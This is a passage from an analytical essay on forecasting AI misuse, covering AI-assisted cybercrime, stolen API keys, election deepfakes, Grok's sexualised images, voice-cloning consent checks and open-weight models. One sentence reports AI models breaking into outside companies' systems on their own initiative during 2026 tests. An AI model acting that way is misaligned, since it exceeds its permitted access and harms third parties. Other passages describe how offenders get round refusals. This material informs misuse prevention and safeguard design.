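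The companies agree that most offenders used AI to improve crimes they were already committing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), written after the company had reported on more than 40 networks, says that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers most often used language models for research and solving technical problems, as other users do.

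Still, professional offenders have used AI for more than dull work. The same Google researchers found criminals preparing to exploit a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. They have high confidence, based on the style of the code, that AI helped find the flaw, and they may have stopped the attack. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that a suspected criminal had used agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Google had still not seen anyone carry out a fully autonomous attack on a real target. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the change as gradual, with AI making familiar methods faster.

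The companies and the forum researchers disagree most about beginners. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, it concluded that dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise the AI's work, not by their technical skill. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to make tools for attacks.

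That percentage covers only people caught breaking rules on hacking, so it does not show how many criminals use AI in this way. Anthropic's strongest example of a lowered barrier is a lone French-speaking activist who, in the spring of 2026, took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. To show that AI made this possible, one would have to know what the activist could do without it, but an AI company sees only what its users do with the model. Hughes and colleagues are also sceptical of a campaign that Anthropic attributed to state-sponsored hackers in November 2025, citing a critical article that suggests the AI's attempts often failed.

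Both accounts could be right. A few determined people may gain a great deal from agents while most beginners gain nothing, with company reports covering the successful few and forums showing the more typical experience. The forum study is therefore the better guide to widespread misuse, and the company reports are better evidence about first appearances and large losses. Both accounts have experienced offenders adopting the tools early, as the theory predicted. The theory's prediction about beginners holds for the forums, but the company reports suggest it may not hold for those willing to persist.

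In 2026, AI models also broke into outside companies' systems on their own initiative during tests. Gizmodo contrasts these break-ins with attacks by human hackers using AI. No human offender chose the targets, so the break-ins were failures of control rather than misuse.

### AI tools as targets

Criminals have also begun to steal access to AI models. A company whose software uses a model needs an access key, a secret code that identifies it to the model's provider. According to Anthropic, a criminal can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, and the activity seems to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

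One Russian-speaking criminal had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies. After getting keys from an AI business, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Google's investigators also dealt with thefts of private models, source code and prompts. One healthcare company lost drug research and a model to a group that threatened to publish both unless it paid.

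Clarke's CRAVED list fits these thefts well. Keys are valuable, easy to copy and easy to resell, and they are available because customers accidentally expose them. Forum users often reach the limits on their own accounts and look for cheap ones, so there is also plenty of demand. A forecast that covers only crimes committed with a model will miss the theft of access to it.

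## Does the theory forecast better than expert judgement?

A group of experts listed the copying of private AI models among crimes to prepare for about eight years before Google's investigators dealt with thefts of such models. Experts are the obvious people to ask about future misuse, so routine activity theory is worth using only if it improves on their judgement or adds to it. It also has to compete with a rule of thumb that takes no research, which is that people first misuse a new technology for sex, scams and spam.

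### What experts expected

The experts' list comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), which drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes, campaign groups and technology companies, and they considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

Their main argument resembles the expected gain calculation. If AI does work that used to need skilled people, more offenders can carry out an attack, each can attack more often, and victims who were not worth the effort become worthwhile. Their example is spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one victim. They also argue that AI can keep offenders anonymous and distant from their victims, which may make people more willing to offend as well as more able to. Cohen and Felson's theory leaves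 out this effect on willingness.

Brundage and colleagues predicted what would happen better than when it would happen. They expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech, and the fraud on the British energy company, if it used AI, came a year later. They also expected AI to find security flaws for attackers, but the case Google reported, in which AI probably found one for criminals, dates from May 2026, more than three years after the five-year period ended. They quoted a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That prediction is still hard to score because a successful attacker has no reason to reveal that AI helped.

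*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) included no scenarios involving sexual images, although Reddit closed its deepfakes forum in the month the paper was published. The paper warned that its scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that people would invent other uses. But this misuse had already begun, and it fits the paper's definition of malicious use, which covered attempts to undermine an individual's security.

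A workshop at University College London in February 2019 went further and ranked possible crimes. The organisers invited 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 from companies, and asked them to look up to 15 years ahead. The delegates worked in small groups and rated each crime on four dimensions:

- **Harm** to victims or society.
- **Criminal profit**, which meant whatever the offender wanted, including terror or a ruined reputation as well as money.
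- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime was.
- **Defeatability**, which, despite its name, was high when a crime was hard to stop.

The organisers averaged the groups' ratings, put the four dimensions on a common scale, and combined them:

concern = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + criminal profit)

The first sum estimates how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second estimates how bad it would be. Suppose a crime scores 1.5 for achievability and 1 for defeatability, but −1 each for harm and profit. The sums are 2.5 and −2, so the crime scores −2 and ranks near the bottom, even though it is very likely to happen.

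| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio or video impersonation (the highest), driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots, sale of bogus AI services, corrupting training data, AI-driven cyberattacks, attack drones, locking people out of online services, tricking face recognition, market manipulation |
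| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forgery (the lowest) |

The organisers counted 18 crimes but described 20. They also admitted that the news had influenced the delegates, who were anxious about interference in elections.

The top choice was good, since frauds with fake voices and faces have caused some of the largest documented losses, such as Arup's. The bottom choice, forgery, looks worse. The delegates used the term for selling generated art or music under a false name, and they rated it both the least harmful and the least likely to succeed. They were thinking mainly of paintings that had to fool a gallery, but four years later people were flooding the magazine Clarkesworld with generated stories, which is much the same offence.

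The ranking had no entry for sexual images, although the Reddit forum had opened 15 months earlier. The low harm rating for AI-assisted stalking suggests a possible reason. The delegates accepted that stalking can be extremely damaging, but each offence has one victim and they saw no way to commit it on a large scale. The same reasoning would put sexual deepfakes near the bottom. It overlooks the possibility that many offenders will each choose their own victim, as users of undressing services later did.

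*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) compares the misuse OpenAI expected with what it found after it began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The company had prepared for misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code. It stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of generated text because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles, but the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

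This is better evidence than most because OpenAI could see what people used the model for, but it published no breakdown of the cases. It also reviewed proposed uses and made developers join a waiting list, which may have kept out some of the people it feared. Propagandists working for a government would have tried harder to avoid notice than sellers of diet pills.

### Did deepfakes sway elections?

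The forecast that generative AI would be used for political deception lasted longer than any other expert forecast about the technology. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world. That year's elections tested the forecast. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections.

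Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive fake would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, and found that one video in the database showed a hired actor and involved no AI.

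Other collections were also small. The German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 incidents in 50 countries. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, treats all 215 as disinformation, but the panel's own announcement (IPIE, 2025) describes the collection as covering every reported political use, including ordinary campaigning. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count in which conventional fakes, such as misleadingly edited videos, were about seven times as common as AI ones in the 2024 US election.

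The expected gain formula may explain why the experts were wrong about 2024. A fake that might help win an election is worth far more than the few hundred dollars needed to make one without AI, so anyone willing to make one could already afford it. AI therefore made little difference, just as it made little difference to the cost of defrauding a finance office. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the hard part is getting a false story in front of people, and that most people who accept it already agreed with it.

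The penalty probably mattered too. The fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick during the campaign. This one case doesn't prove that the punishment deterred others, who may have doubted that voters would believe the president was phoning them. But *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

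Two years later, the number of AI-generated political ads grew quickly. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that researchers had found 33 such ads for the US midterm elections by May and 164 by early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) puts the count at 220 in mid-October. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the vote, reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 promoting AI ads in 2024. The Wesleyan researchers found ads partly through news reports and disclaimers, so some of the growth may come from more coverage and searching.

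Candidates and their supporters ran these ads openly, so the ads were mostly not the misuse that experts had feared. About 69% of the ads in the September count did not disclose their use of AI, and no federal rule required them to. Routine activity theory offers little insight into conduct that the law allows, beyond the point that nobody had the job of preventing it.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republicans, whose side had paid for 90% of the ads, suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the most frequently deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results show that the ads were not decisive, but they are weak evidence about persuasion, because the ads may have helped Republicans a little in a bad year and nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them.

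Covert propaganda of the kind that Brundage and colleagues described has also appeared. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped in October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, some of which published them. The experts were right that this would happen, but the large effect on elections that many people expected has not yet appeared.

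### What collections of incidents can show

Scoring the forecasters on more than elections requires a general collection of misuse cases. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They inferred each offender's goal from the reporting, and the most common goals were manipulating opinion (27%), making money (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (6%).

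These percentages are shares of 249 uses of a tactic, so a case involving two tactics counts twice. The categories also split up sexual images, counting their sale as making money and their use in bullying as harassment. Regrouping the counts and excluding 37 uses by researchers testing the systems gives a more direct test of the rule of thumb.

| Type of misuse | Uses of a tactic | Share |
|---|---|---|
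| Manipulating opinion | 65 | 31% |
| Scams and fraud | 43 | 20% |
| Other money-making, such as content farms | 38 | 18% |
| Sexual images of adults or children | 31 | 15% |
| Everything else | 35 | 17% |

Sex, scams and spam, the three categories in the rule of thumb, make up 53% of the reported misuse if content farms count as spam. The rule leaves out the largest single category, which the experts worried about most. Cyberattacks, another of their main concerns, account for only 3 of the 212 uses.

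Nobody should read these shares as the true distribution of misuse. Marchal and colleagues warn that reporters favour sensational stories, and that companies may keep quiet about attacks on their systems. A case gets into such a collection only if several things happen:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the press covers it

A fake nude of a school pupil may go uncollected because the pupil never finds out about it, is too ashamed to tell anyone, or has parents who want to keep the story out of the news. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chances of a fake being discovered, then reported, then collected are 0.9, 1 and 0.5 for a fake recording of a politician, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 for the fake nude. The collection would then include 45 of every 100 fake recordings but one of every 500 fake nudes. If it contained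 equal numbers of both, the fake nudes would really be 225 times as common.

Collections also count stories equally, though they differ greatly in size. The $25 million fraud on Arup is one case in Marchal and colleagues' data. A collection that treated Grok's millions of sexualised images as one event would give them the same weight as a single fake photograph. The AI Incident Database groups all the articles about an event, so its entry on AI-made and manipulated media in Turkey's 2023 election contains 22 reports but counts once. This keeps heavy coverage from inflating the count, but events with no coverage are still missing.

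Incident databases sometimes record the press's worries as incidents. *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, discusses elections in the United States, Britain, India and South Africa in general. It describes no particular fake, yet the monitor's software classified it as a case in which deepfakes had directly led to harm. Anyone who counted such entries to check whether experts were right to fear election deepfakes would partly be counting the experts' own warnings.

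The FBI's figures on AI-related complaints do not depend on the press, but they depend even more on victims, who have to know or suspect that AI was involved. They also cover losses reported to an internet crime centre, so they capture fraud much better than humiliation. For sexual images, directly searching the sites where people post them is more reliable than using any general collection, and such searches found far more than the news reported.

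Incident collections are more useful for listing offences than for ranking them. Marchal and colleagues noticed, for example, that people were already using AI to imitate the dead. TikTok users gave voices to dead or missing children in 2023, and activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings in February 2024. Anyone who had read this before September 2025 would have had a good reason to check whether Sora made videos of dead people. Such videos were the hardest misuse to foresee in the Sora ranking, but they were therefore somewhat easier to foresee than they seemed.

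### Comparing the forecasters

The evidence allows a rough score for each method.

| | Order | Timing | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Named most kinds of misuse, but gave politics and large attacks more attention than sexual images, spam and pranks | Looked 5 to 15 years ahead and were often early | Right about impersonation fraud, too pessimistic about elections so far, and too little concerned with harm to individuals |
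| Routine activity theory | Fits most of the record, but mostly in hindsight | Can separate days from months | A target's value points to the largest financial losses, but not to distress |
| Sex, scams and spam | Right for deepfakes and the early voice software, wrong for ElevenLabs and Sora | Gives no dates | Gives no estimate |

The comparison is unfair to the experts, because they published their forecasts in advance and nobody seems to have done the same with the theory. Its ranking for Sora, for example, was made after the event. The rule of thumb also benefits from hindsight, since anyone who remembers the early internet knows that it works. The experts also weren't predicting which misuse would come first. The London delegates ranked crimes by concern, and the 15-year period they considered does not end until 2034.

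Still, more warning would not have corrected the pattern in the experts' mistakes. They started from the worst the technology could do and asked who might want that. A forecaster using the theory starts from what people already do and asks which part has become easier. In 2018 that approach pointed to the sexual fakes people were making on Reddit, while the experts' approach pointed to forged speeches by heads of state.

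Experts can also foresee consequences that the theory would not suggest. Brundage and colleagues predicted that convincing forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence against them, and Marchal and colleagues found public figures already doing so. A politician can call a real recording fake without anyone misusing AI, as long as the public knows that fakes exist. A theory about offenders, targets and guardians does not easily account for this.

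### What the theory adds to the rule of thumb

For guessing only the subject of the first bad headline, the rule of thumb is nearly as good as the theory and much quicker. It mainly misses mischief, such as the ElevenLabs trolls, the degrading Sora clips and the racist role-play with GPT-3, which mostly had nothing to do with sex, scams or spam. With "pranks" added, the rule would cover nearly every first case in the record.

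But a longer list is a weaker forecast. The rule does not predict which of the four will come first, but the theory sometimes can, as with voice cloning, where the order of fraud and pranks depended on the price of a clone. The theory also explains why a misuse does not appear when expected, as with political deception in 2024, when AI removed a cost that had never been the obstacle.

The best argument for the theory is that it identifies the missing guardian. A company can't act on the forecast "people will make sexual images". Asking who could refuse the request, who would notice the result and who would lose money leads to particular people, such as the managers of X, the families of dead celebrities on Sora and the editor of Clarkesworld. These three cases called for different protection, though a rule of thumb might class them all as unwanted content.

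It is easy to name a missing guardian after the harm, but a forecaster has to do so before the release. A sensible product manager could also ask the theory's questions without having heard of Cohen and Felson. The theory's contribution may therefore be modest, like that of a checklist, though the record suggests that companies often did not ask these questions. The theory also does not supply the list of offences to consider, and the best sources for that are experts and incident collections.

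### Rare attacks by a few skilled people

All of this applies to misuse that many people want to commit. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that some of the most worrying attacks may come from individuals or small groups with very unusual aims, such as lone terrorists. The theory is weakest for these attacks, because a handful of people have no pattern of daily life that a criminologist could study, and there may be no record of the same offence by older methods. The rule of thumb doesn't help either, and the first attack may be the worst.

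The waiting-time formula shows how little an early calm would prove. Suppose that 20 people have the skill to carry out a catastrophic attack with a new model, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of trying it successfully on any day. The expected wait is 1 ÷ (20 × 0.00001), or 5,000 days, which is almost 14 years. The chance that nothing happens in the first two years is:

e^(−730 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 86%

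If the true risk were ten times lower, the chance of two quiet years would be about 99%. Someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 47% after two quiet years. A quiet period is much more informative for a common misuse. If a forecaster expected one offence a day from a million users, the chance of two weeks without any would be less than one in a million, and the forecaster could safely conclude that the estimate was wrong.

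The rare attack may still matter more. If it caused $10 billion of damage (another invented figure), one attack every 14 years would average about $730 million a year, close to the total AI-related losses the FBI counted for 2025. A developer that ranked misuse by how often it had occurred would rank this attack last until it happened.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but a stronger model may increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. If it does, two years without an attack under one model are poor evidence about the next. OpenAI's approach of releasing a model gradually and learning from what users do worked for medical spam because the spam appeared quickly and in large amounts, but a company cannot learn this way about an attack that happens only once.

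For such attacks, forecasters have to rely mostly on expert judgement, because a specialist can say which steps are difficult and test whether a model makes them easier. The idea of a guardian is still of some use. Brundage and colleagues noted that someone planning to bomb a crowd with a drone also needs explosives, and that many countries restrict explosive materials and have security services that catch people trying to buy them. AI might fly the drone without making the explosives any easier to get. A forecaster who cannot estimate how many people would attempt such an attack can still ask which steps somebody is watching, and whether the new model lets an attacker avoid those steps.

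## What can developers do before and at release?

When people use an AI model through its developer's own app or website, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer manages the place where the misuse happens. Some safeguards make an offence take more work, which raises c, the cost of an attempt in the expected gain formula. Others make a penalty more likely, which raises q. A developer can also hold a capability back until somebody is ready to deal with its misuse, which shortens the guardian lag.

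### Effort and risk stop different offences

Two offences from the earlier table of invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose the developer either charges $5 a video or keeps records that double the chance of a penalty.

| Expected gain per attempt | No safeguard | $5 charge | Doubled chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video call to a finance office | $150 | $145 | −$450 |
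| Insulting video of a famous person | $3.90 | −$1.10 | $3.80 |

The charge deters the prankster but makes almost no difference to the fraudster. The records deter the fraudster, who could go to prison, but have little effect on the prankster, who has little to lose except an account. Both safeguards would be weaker in practice, because a monthly subscription costs very little per video for someone who makes hundreds, and a fraudster can sign up with a stolen card.

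### Refusals

The most common way to make misuse take more effort is to refuse requests. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, and they run separate filters, such as Sora's, on what users ask for and what the model produces.

As the complaints about Sora showed, refusals also affect honest users, who far outnumber abusers. Suppose that an app receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive, and that its filter stops 98% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It would stop 980 abusive requests and refuse 9,990 harmless ones, about ten for each abusive request stopped. The developer can loosen the filter, but then more abuse gets through.

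### Grok after the January restrictions

Some of the best evidence on how refusals work in a large public service comes from Grok. After a surge of sexualised images began at the end of 2025, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it announced technical restrictions meant to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology then examined what Grok still produced between 19 February and 27 March.

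Researchers set up ten accounts that opened the page of Grok's latest replies at random times each day, and collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the pictures were still available for 50,041. An AI model picked out 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One person checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

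The restrictions therefore did not end the abuse. It continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%.

This 3% measures something different from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that 65% of Grok's images were sexualised during the surge, so comparing the two doesn't show that the restrictions worked. The Center sampled single images and counted any that showed someone in underwear or swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. The Delft researchers sampled conversations and counted only those in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture and Grok made it. A picture of a woman who was already wearing a bikini in the original photograph could therefore count towards the 65% but not the 3%. The Delft figure also leaves out pictures that had disappeared by the time of the analysis, some of which may have been abusive ones that X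 had removed.

Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell. X could find out by applying the same definition to its own images from both periods. X turned down the researchers' request for data in late 2025.

Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people in the pictures (414 of 1,822). This share is rough, because the software that sorted people into groups such as celebrities, politicians and private individuals was right only 52% of the time. Fontana and colleagues consider it conservative, since some people in the other groups may also be private, but the software could also have wrongly labelled some people as private.

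It is difficult to refuse only the abusive requests. Only 5.2% of the conversations involved a request for swimwear, while 60.4% involved a request to make clothing more revealing. Users also asked to change the pose, fabric or camera angle, and some supplied one picture of a person and another of a costume. Asking for a shorter dress is harmless in many settings but abusive when the picture shows a stranger, so a filter that looks for explicit words will miss many abusive requests. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the pictures, the conversation and the result together before Grok posts anything. A stricter check would also refuse some legitimate edits, such as those a clothes shop makes to its own photographs.

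Nine users were responsible for 20.3% of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each. If X had closed every account after its first case, and nobody had returned under another name, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. The other 55% were each user's first case in the sample, and only a refusal could have stopped them.

### What voice-cloning companies check

By 1 February 2023, nine days after the launch, ElevenLabs had announced three safeguards in response to trolls using its service to make celebrities' voices say slurs (Love, 2023, *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*). People with free accounts could no longer create custom voices, the company would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and it would release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio. None of these safeguards checked whether people had agreed to have their voices copied.

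Two years later, Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, used six services to try to clone an employee's voice from public recordings. Brookman (2025) gave the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*.

| Company | Proof that the speaker agreed | Details needed for an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar promise | More than a name and email address |
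| Speechify | A ticked box or similar promise | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar promise | Name, email address or both |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar promise | Name, email address or both |
| Descript | A specific phrase, spoken aloud | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | A specific phrase, spoken aloud | More than a name and email address |

The testers easily made a voice clone with each of the four services that relied on a user's promise. Only Resemble AI both required a spoken phrase and asked for more than a name or email address. Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some of the information came from the companies, and that not all of them replied.

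For voice cloning, requiring a spoken phrase is a better check than accepting a user's promise, because a public recording is unlikely to contain the phrase and the user normally needs the speaker's cooperation. But Consumer Reports noted that users could easily bypass Descript's version, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

Asking users to read a phrase aloud before they clone a voice is useless if the software doesn't compare the phrase with the recording. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), a request for American regulators to act against Speechify, describes this failure. By July 2026 Speechify was showing users a script to read, but it accepted any words and also let them upload a recording instead. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message of the fake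 New Hampshire call. Speechify's voices also read out scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. Law students wrote the complaint to persuade regulators, and it does not include Speechify's side, but anyone with a subscription could repeat the tests.

Consent checks make legitimate voice cloning harder when the voice's owner cannot read out a new phrase. Someone who has lost their voice to illness, for example, may have only old recordings. A company could review such cases by hand, but that would be slower and more expensive.

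Consumer Reports also recommends that companies detect and block clones of celebrities' and politicians' voices. A service can do this by comparing each new voice with a list of well-known ones. If it worked, this check would have stopped the Emma Watson clips and the fake Biden call. It would not protect people from calls that imitate their relatives, because the list would not include private individuals. It could also block honest users, such as the candidate with laryngitis who cloned his own voice.

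### Payment records and traceable output

A payment card usually identifies a customer better than an email address does. If a company also records what each account makes, it can connect a harmful recording to the person who paid for it. Consumer Reports recommends collecting card details for this purpose and adding watermarks, which are signals in a recording or picture that help others recognise it as AI-made.

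Records that identify users deter only people who expect someone to use those records. When a magician used ElevenLabs to make the fake Biden call, the company had already limited voice cloning to paying users, and been able to trace what they made, for a year. X had put Grok's image generation behind a subscription before the Delft researchers began collecting data, so it should have had payment details for most of the users who obtained sexual fakes. A fifth of those users still obtained more than one.

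The main drawback for honest users is a loss of privacy. Some people, such as journalists who fear government retaliation, have good reason to leave no record, and others have no bank card. A visible watermark can also spoil an advertisement or a film, and is useful only while it stays on the picture. Hughes and colleagues saw growing demand on criminal forums in 2026 for services that remove the watermarks AI companies add to images.

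### Holding a capability back

Under staged access, a developer lets a small group use a capability before everyone else. Claburn, in the technology news site The Register, mentions that OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, and that Microsoft decided not to release a similar model, VALL-E 2.

The waiting-time formula gives a rough idea of how long staged access can delay the first misuse. If a million users would commit the first offence after one day on average, a thousand similar users would take a thousand days. Choosing the users carefully should lengthen the wait further, but then the developer learns little about what trolls would do, and honest users outside the group have to wait too. The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to prepare, because otherwise the same users get access later with no better protection in place.

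Developers can help others prepare by warning them. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A bank that followed this advice would close off one kind of fraud before the tool became widely available, although its customers would lose a quick way to log in. A public warning can also teach offenders about a weakness, but developers can reduce that risk by telling banks and platforms privately first.

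Anthropic took a stronger step in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improved. Making release depend on working protection instead of a date is the most direct way to shorten the guardian lag, which could in principle fall to zero.

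The pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that this delay is meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights. Both decisions leave current models available, so misuse of those can continue. Customers have to wait for better models. Investors did not seem to mind, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. It is too early to tell whether the pause will reduce misuse, which will depend on how much better the filters are when releases resume.

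### Prices as a gauge of safeguards

Offenders hide what they do, so a developer may struggle to tell whether its safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching the prices of illicit image services. In 2023 a forum user advertised sexual fakes of any woman at $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. People pay for such services partly because mainstream tools refuse to make the pictures. A rising price would suggest that refusals were getting harder to avoid, and a falling price would suggest that they were failing. During the Grok surge, users could get similar pictures by posting a reply on X, so they had much less reason to pay a specialist.

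Prices are easy to collect because sellers advertise them, but they depend on more than safeguards. Some undressing websites charged as little as six cents a picture in 2024. That price could be lower than the $1 forum price because of weaker safeguards, cheaper computing, better downloadable models or more competition between sellers. Comparing the price of a forbidden picture with that of an ordinary AI picture would remove some of the effect of cheaper computing. Neither price accounts for pictures people make themselves.

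### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model, and it loses that control when it publishes the weights. It cannot refuse requests to copies running on other people's computers, trace their outputs or withdraw them. Most filters are also easy to remove from a downloaded copy.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how far people have taken advantage of this by looking for image models customised to produce one real person's likeness. It found almost 35,000 that anyone could download, nearly all of them on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Of 2,000 studied more closely, 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a model took about 15 minutes on a home computer with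 a powerful graphics card, and people began making them at a faster rate after the release of Flux, a new downloadable image model, in August 2024.

For ethical reasons, the researchers judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any pictures. Their figures reflect what people could make with the models rather than what they did make. Many models had descriptions that indicated a sexual purpose, but others may have been for fan art or jokes. On the other hand, the count leaves out privately shared models, and a single model can produce any number of pictures.

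The Grok surge supports the argument that refusing requests deters casual offenders by making misuse take more effort, although critics call refusals pointless when people can download a model that never refuses. People had been able to download image models for more than three years before the surge. If everyone who wanted sexual fakes had already been making them at home, the new feature would have changed little. Instead, the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, and a large share were sexualised. Many of those users could presumably have installed a model earlier but had not bothered. The public audience on X was probably part of the attraction too, so the surge doesn't measure the effect of effort alone.

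The criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied provide further support. As ways round the safeguards on mainstream chatbots became harder to find, users shared methods for downloadable models instead, but these models were slower, less capable and needed expensive hardware. According to Claburn, the researcher who wrote the Consumer Reports audit also thinks that voice-cloning companies should act even though free tools exist.

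This reply is weaker for offences in which a few determined people do most of the harm. A fraudster hoping for $50,000 will spend an afternoon setting up a free program. One skilled person can also remove the effort for everyone else, as the undressing websites do by reducing the process to one click. The effort is therefore likely to deter casual offenders only until someone sells them an easy version.

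A developer that plans to publish its weights can first leave sexual images out of the training data and test how easily others could add the ability to generate them. The Oxford researchers doubt that this can prevent deepfakes completely, because customising a model works so well. Keeping the weights private would be more effective, but it would hurt artists, researchers and small companies that adapt models for lawful work, as well as people who do not want a company to see their requests. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a developer has to forecast their misuse before deciding to publish.

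## What can platforms, banks, telephone companies and the law do afterwards?

When a developer's safeguards fail or do not apply, protection depends on organisations an offender still has to use, such as the website that displays a fake picture, the bank that moves the money and the telephone company that carries the call. They usually act after the misuse has begun, and most cannot see which tool the offender used.

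### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025, announcing that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them a year to prepare.

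Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether these two events reduced the trade in sexual fakes elsewhere. From November 2024 to September 2025 they counted weekly posts on three websites, and on two of them they also counted contributors who had not posted in the previous two months. One site was 4chan, whose Adult Requests board consists mostly of people asking for fakes. The researchers called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

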